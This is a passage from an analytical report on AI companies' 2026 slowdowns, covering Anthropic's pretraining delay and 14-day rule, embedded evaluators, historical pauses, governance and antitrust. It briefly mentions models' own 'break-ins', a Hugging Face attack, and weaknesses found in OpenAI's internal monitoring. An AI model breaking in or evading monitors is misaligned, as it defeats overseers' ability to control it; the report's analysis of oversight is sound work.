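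In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. thezvi, often a harsh critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both points. A company that mainly wanted weak federal rules would have little reason to ask for either.

A waiting period is also an odd way to hold back competitors, because it most hurts the company whose new models speed up research the most. On METR's evidence, that could well be Anthropic. Anthropic would still benefit somewhat, since a leader is more likely to stay ahead if everyone has to wait. The charge of capture is plausible for some of what Anthropic has asked Congress to do, but it explains the company's own delay poorly, because Anthropic could have lobbied for the same law without delaying anything.

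### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay. The Straits Times put the rise at about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, and Tech Trenches put it at about 7%. Tech Trenches infers that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost.

That conclusion relies too heavily on one day. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported earlier in the month. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares, but such buying doesn't always raise the price, because other investors know it is coming. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

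Large moves were also normal for Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports that the shares rose from a low of about $74 on 25 November to a high of $123 on 3 December. They gained 8.3% on 3 December alone.

Investors had also known about the delay for five weeks, because the prospectus of 26 October had warned of a delay of "more than a month". They could therefore take it into account before the shares began trading. Only the other measures, such as the 14-day rule, could have been news to them on 30 November, and nobody can separate the effect of these measures from everything else that moved the price.

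Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership, though a delay can be both. The prospectus is the best public evidence that this delay was real. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face expensive lawsuits, so Anthropic has a stronger reason to be accurate there than in an essay. Tech Trenches accepts, for this reason, that the company probably did delay something.

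### Is it hype?

The public may suspect that a company calls its product dangerous to make it sound powerful. In June, Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's warning was "a genuine call to slow down". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic published the warning three days after confidentially filing to sell shares and five days before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company did not answer when Scientific American asked whether it had overstated its models' abilities.

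Tech Trenches finds that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept appearing close to product launches or fundraising. The author admits having no proof that anyone planned this, and the timing is weak evidence. Between the start of September and the end of November, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published its prospectus and listed its shares. Both of Amodei's essays on pacing appeared within 11 days of one of these events, but at least 80 of the 91 days in that period were equally close to one, so an essay published on a random date would probably have looked just as suspicious.

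In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept warning about AI even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. A critic has no reason to accept this assertion of good faith. Anthropic's reporting on its own acceleration is better evidence. METR thought the company's August risk report understated the acceleration, and Anthropic later redacted much of the evidence for METR's higher estimate. A company trying to impress investors with the speed of its research would more likely have given a higher estimate and published the evidence for it.

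Giansiracusa also said in June that there was "zero chance" of a coordinated slowdown, and there still hasn't been one. Companies have since announced smaller slowdowns, which would be more convincing to their critics if outsiders could check them.

### Dates that nobody outside can see

Outsiders didn't see Anthropic's original plan to start pretraining in November, and they won't see the run begin. To confirm the delay, they would need an internal plan from before the decision to delay that shows Anthropic meant to start in November, and logs from its computing clusters that show no large run began before January. The logs alone wouldn't be enough, because a company that was never going to be ready until January would have the same ones.

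To check the 14-day rule, an inspector would need a log of every job that used the new model during the wait. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei says an evaluator could judge which jobs count as safety work, but doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish such a log.

AI companies train models inside private data centres, so a slowdown is harder to check than a limit on nuclear missiles, whose silos inspectors can look for. The Fudan analysis notes that a company could announce a slowdown and continue developing models internally. Someone has to look at the records from inside, because satellite pictures of a data centre can't show whether its chips are serving customers, doing safety research or training the next model.

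### What the companies promised evaluators

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. In September, he called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside large banks. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

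Amodei admitted that this was necessary because, although Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Musk replied only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not endorse any specific policy.

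The companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was for employees to watch the evaluators as they worked. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

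### What access they got

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessment staff have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can redact information in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

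Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share details of a model's architecture after an internal review if they are important enough. The six evaluators also work separately from the rest of METR, so colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see what they learn. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means fewer people can check the evaluators' reasoning.

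Other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

These terms are better than those the companies were reportedly seeking ten days earlier, and METR should be able to learn a good deal. But Anthropic is a large company, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He adds that big banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. A more basic difference is that Anthropic chose METR and no law obliges it to keep METR there, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner or send it away.

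Less public information is available about outside access at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research's test of its internal monitoring involved only two people for three weeks (METR, 2026). That was enough to find weaknesses in the monitoring, but not to confirm that OpenAI had stopped training in September.

### What redaction leaves unproved

METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic was separate from the embedded programme, but it is the best example so far of what deep access can produce. Anthropic redacted parts of it, including the analysis of what might stop its research from speeding up further, so readers must trust METR on the most important question.

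METR also has to trust Anthropic to some extent. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the cuts were reasonable. It still had to take many of Anthropic's statements on good faith, and it warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to deceive it. Embedded evaluators can look up more for themselves, but they may not know about a document that nobody mentions.

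Redaction should be much less of a problem for checking a slowdown than for measuring acceleration. An evaluator could confirm that no training run above a certain size began before a certain date, or that no capabilities project used the new model for 14 days. Neither statement would help a competitor train a better model. Anthropic could make its measures far more convincing, at little commercial risk, by asking METR to publish such statements. None of the reviews METR had listed by 5 November was an audit of a pause.

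### Has any rival followed?

If one company's slowdown leads others to slow down too, it is worth much more than the few days or weeks it gains directly. Amodei believes responsible practices spread this way. But companies also respond to the same incidents, officials and public worries, so two may take similar steps without either copying the other.

| Earlier step | What a rival did next | Other possible reasons |
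|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | – |
| Anthropic publishes a safety framework, September 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others published their own | Governments were asking for them |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June | A government request |
| OpenAI stops some training, July and August 2026 | Anthropic paused riskier training environments | Its own models' break-ins |
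| Anthropic promises embedded evaluators, September 2026 | OpenAI promised the same | Public alarm after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic delays pretraining and adopts a 14-day wait, November 2026 | Nothing comparable by early December | – |

The promise to give evaluators access is the clearest case of imitation. Altman made his soon after Amodei made his own, named Amodei and offered the same kind of access. But he said OpenAI had already spent weeks discussing the need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei may have influenced when Altman spoke and what he offered more than what he believed.

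The safety frameworks probably spread through both example and pressure. Anthropic's came first and gave others a model. The British government also asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and many companies promised frameworks at a second summit in Seoul the following May.

OpenAI reportedly limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the American government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), although the move looks like a copy of Anthropic's caution with Mythos. In an executive order earlier that month, the government had asked companies to submit models for voluntary safety testing for 30 days before release. Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI indirectly, by making officials worry about models like Mythos.

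OpenAI published its proposal for limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's November essay, so the proposal can't have been a response to the essay's reception. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. The company did not adopt a waiting period or delay a training run.

So far, rivals have matched documents and promises of access more readily than delays, as you would expect if they copy what demands little of them. But embedded evaluators could make later slowdowns easier to copy, because a company that can check that its rival has paused has less reason to fear being the only one to stop.

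A few days is also too short to judge the response to Anthropic's waiting period. A better test will come when OpenAI or Google finishes its next frontier model. If either company keeps that model out of capabilities research for two weeks, and no incident or government request explains the delay, Anthropic's example will be the most likely reason.

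## Would companies slow down when it costs them most?

In September, Altman wrote that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. No frontier developer has yet had to keep such a promise when slowing down would hurt it most. The slowdowns of 2026 mostly lasted days or weeks, and the companies kept selling their existing models. In a harder case, a company would have a finished model that could put it in first place, a rival a few weeks behind, and private evidence that its own research was speeding up. There is no public record of a developer stopping in that position, so the best evidence comes from people in other fields who had to decide whether to stop.

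### Biologists who put off their experiments

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined genes from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, every scientist complied, although no law required it and nobody had been harmed.

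The deferral lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into rules for the researchers it funded.

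The scientists with the best information stopped first, on weak evidence, and restarted once they had safeguards. Most of the hazards turned out to be much smaller than they had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. The pause did little damage. But the scientists gave up only a few months of one line of research, and so did their competitors. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after the deferral had ended. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with helping to keep research from getting ahead of the understanding of its risks, but doubts that commercial rivals will restrain themselves as scientific ones did.

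The pause on bird flu research looks less impressive. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, after a public outcry, 39 researchers announced a 60-day halt to work on making the virus more transmissible. The halt lasted until January 2013, when the researchers ended it in countries whose governments had settled the conditions for such work. Researchers in the United States or with American funding had to wait for new rules.

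The two teams lost a year of follow-up experiments, but they published their most valuable results during the pause. An AI company would be in a similar position if it trained a model that alarmed people and then delayed the next one. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted about six times as long because governments needed more time to make decisions. A company choosing the length of its own pause might take this into account.

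### An airliner that kept flying

Boeing resembles an AI company more closely because it had a product, a rival and private evidence of danger. In 2010, Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded by fitting new engines to its old 737 instead of designing a new plane. The engines changed how the 737 MAX handled, so Boeing added software that could automatically push the nose down. A faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger the software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about the software.

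Homeland Security Newswire treats this as a clear case of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. The response to the first crash, which killed 189 people in October 2018, is even more relevant here. Within weeks, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Boeing and the FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people, and governments grounded the plane within days. The American grounding lasted 20 months, and Boeing put the cost at around $20 billion.

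Halting the 737 MAX after its first crash would have been expensive for Boeing, but probably less expensive than what followed. Boeing's managers therefore misjudged their own interest as well as neglecting the public's. An AI company's leaders could make the same mistake even if they would bear most of the loss from a disaster.

Some companies accept large losses for safety. In 1982, after someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in Chicago, Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles, which cost it roughly $100 million. But its customers already knew about the danger and would have stopped buying Tylenol anyway. Research speeding up inside an AI company doesn't frighten customers, and no official can take a model out of use the way governments grounded the 737 MAX.

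### Who could order a halt?

A chief executive can stop a training run in an afternoon, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic supported the pauses of 2026. Stopping is harder when the chief executive wants to continue. A board can overrule or replace them, but when OpenAI's board tried to replace its chief executive in 2023, it lost the staff's support within days.

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a public purpose in its charter. This lets them order an expensive halt but doesn't require them to. If they choose profit instead, only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue them for getting the balance wrong. In a listed company, those shareholders must together own shares worth $2 million, or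 2% of the company if that is less. Courts also give directors of ordinary companies wide discretion, so the special status probably matters less than who is on the board.

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which makes them more independent than the chief executive, but they know less about its research. They can't stop a training run themselves, so they would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them, which is slow when a new model could be at work within days. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

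OpenAI's non-profit foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors deciding safety and security questions must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, which is a stronger requirement than the ordinary duty to balance interests. The foundation's safety committee can also block a model's release, but a company can accelerate its research with a model it never releases. The foundation also held about a quarter of the business after the restructuring, so it would lose a good deal of money if a long halt reduced the company's value.

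Large investors would also lose from a slowdown. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and will share in its revenue until 2030. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft and Amazon also supply much of the labs' computing power, which gives them more influence than their votes do.

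Anthropic's stock-market listing in November makes it harder to slow down secretly. Executives can't tell investors that the next model is on schedule while holding it back, and employees who know about an important undisclosed halt can't lawfully trade the shares. If the company halts publicly, its share price reacts immediately, and shareholders may sue if it falls. But the money from the listing would let the company survive a six-month slowdown without asking investors for more.

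thezvi objects that Amodei, who promises that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't build AI safely, doesn't explain why he thinks he would notice. The company also dropped its earlier promise to pause without adequate safeguards, so if the moment came, its leaders would have to be persuaded by evidence they had good reason to doubt.

### When rivals agree to slow together

A company can slow down by itself without breaking antitrust law, but companies that agree to slow down together might break it. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* explains the difference with four carmakers. Each can decide to add a safety feature before building its next car, but they might break the law by agreeing that none of them will build a faster car for several years.

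American law forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts judge these restraints in two ways. If competitors simply agree to restrict output, courts condemn the agreement without examining its effects (the per se rule). If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits to competition against its harms (the rule of reason). A court is therefore much more likely to condemn a promise to slow down together than joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

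Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978, a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous.

Four subscribers to AI services made a similar argument in September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when the heads of the other three publicly supported Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that customers will get less for their money as a result (CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They also cite the July staff letter as part of the plan (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

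The suit has at least two weaknesses. Praising an essay is not obviously an agreement to do anything, and the companies kept releasing new models. The subscribers may also have trouble proving a loss. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which consumers accused Google of holding back innovation in search. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. Still, even a weak case can take years to defend, which may discourage companies from making a more definite agreement.

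Lawyers disagree about the antitrust risk of such an agreement. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have trapped themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety procedures and let any delay follow from those.

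Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety discussions. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging" and suspects that established companies want protection from newcomers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that past and present officials of both parties doubt that companies need an exemption for genuine safety work. The Justice Department official responsible for antitrust said he would meet any developer with a specific concern.

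These assurances fit some kinds of cooperation better than others. In 2014, the two antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and sharing a model's vulnerabilities is similar. Agreeing on when to train the next model is closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption, but many would welcome official guidance. One worries that if officials start weighing safety against competition, they will soon weigh many other social goals too. Another would rather regulate AI in advance, arguing that developers have already shown they lack the incentive to protect the public.

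Antitrust guidance would help, particularly since the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. But new guidance would bind only the agencies that issued it, and private plaintiffs could still sue. So companies have good reason to be careful about joint limits, but the legal risk doesn't excuse them from acting alone. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law.

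### Four proposals for shared limits

The proposals of the autumn differ mainly in whether anyone could make a reluctant company comply:

| Proposal (2026) | What companies would have to do | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| Pachocki's limits, 22 November | Stop at an agreed level of capability until monitoring improves | Unspecified |
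| Altman and Brockman's principles, 30 November | Limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, and prove safeguards at each stage | Unspecified |
| Amodei's waiting period, 30 November | Keep a much stronger model out of capabilities research for 60 to 90 days | A federal agency |

The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Auditors might make it harder to hide a danger, but none of the three measures would make a company slow down. Altman thinks Pachocki's proposal could help the companies develop the safety standards they promised in the accord.

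Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers commit not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model gave the right next token (a small piece of text) a probability of 50% every time, its perplexity would be 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 0.69.

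On OpenAI's internal test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and important abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once scores fell below 0.8. A model that scored about 0.76 began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. That range is his forecast, not the limit he proposes.

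One advantage of a numerical limit is that a company would agree to it before knowing how valuable the next model was. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity measures only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and scored about the same, so a limit just below GPT-4's score would have done little to stop the progress in between. Developers also divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Pachocki accepts that companies would need other measurements too. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that he announced no agreement between companies. Such an agreement would be the kind of joint limit on capabilities that worries antitrust lawyers.

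Altman and Brockman go further in saying that OpenAI would limit how far AI exceeds human intelligence even if alignment worked perfectly, because people might be unable to control something they couldn't understand. The company also complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a great deal, according to NDTV Profit. UA.News observes that the statement gives the government no role, so a company could sign it and continue anyway.

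Of the four, only Amodei's waiting period would bind a company whose leaders had changed their minds. He compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. The law he wants would also require companies to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, so it would cover the part of the business where acceleration happens. Because every developer would have to obey, they wouldn't need an agreement that broke antitrust law.

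His opponents object for different reasons. The French AI company Mistral says that some established companies want rules that favour them over competitors. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but expects that a company such as xAI or Meta could write one that satisfied the law without revealing much. A company could similarly evade the waiting period by disputing which models and research it covers. These loopholes are reasons to write the law carefully, but they don't make Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule a better safeguard, because Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

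### Do voluntary slowdowns lead to rules or delay them?

Companies have long argued that their voluntary measures can lead to regulation. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could begin by voluntarily doing what an international agency might later require, and that countries could then put it into law. Amodei likewise describes Anthropic's November measures as first steps towards the rules he wants. The opposing view is that voluntary measures make a law seem unnecessary, so politicians put it off.

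The history of recombinant DNA research supports both views. The scientists' deferral led to official rules within two years, but those rules applied only to institutions with NIH funding. In 1977, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, some of which would have covered private companies. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, partly because the guidelines already existed, and none passed. Voluntary restraint had therefore helped to take the place of a law covering companies. The bird flu pause followed a similar course. The American government adopted new conditions for funding such work, and in 2014 it stopped funding some of it for three years, but these measures didn't cover privately funded research.

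In AI, several developers published safety frameworks voluntarily from 2023, and California's SB 53 later required large developers to have one. The existing frameworks made that law much easier to write. But thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually follows. A law based on a voluntary practice can still end up requiring a weaker version of it.

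The federal government has so far preferred promises from companies to legislation. Trump and the companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei first called for pacing, and there was still no federal law on AI research by the end of November. The accord probably didn't prevent one, since Trump had opposed restrictions anyway, but it gave him a way to respond to public concern without a law. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite the calls to slow down. The companies have therefore shown rather little restraint for officials to cite as a reason not to legislate.

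Voluntary slowdowns are more likely to lead to good rules if companies record and share what happens. After a year of 14-day waits, Anthropic will know how often its researchers asked for exceptions, how many requests turned out to be capabilities work, and how much later its next model arrived. A legislator choosing between a 14-day and a 90-day wait would need those figures. If Anthropic keeps them to itself, Congress will mainly learn that a company can tolerate 14 days, which could make the weaker rule seem more reasonable.
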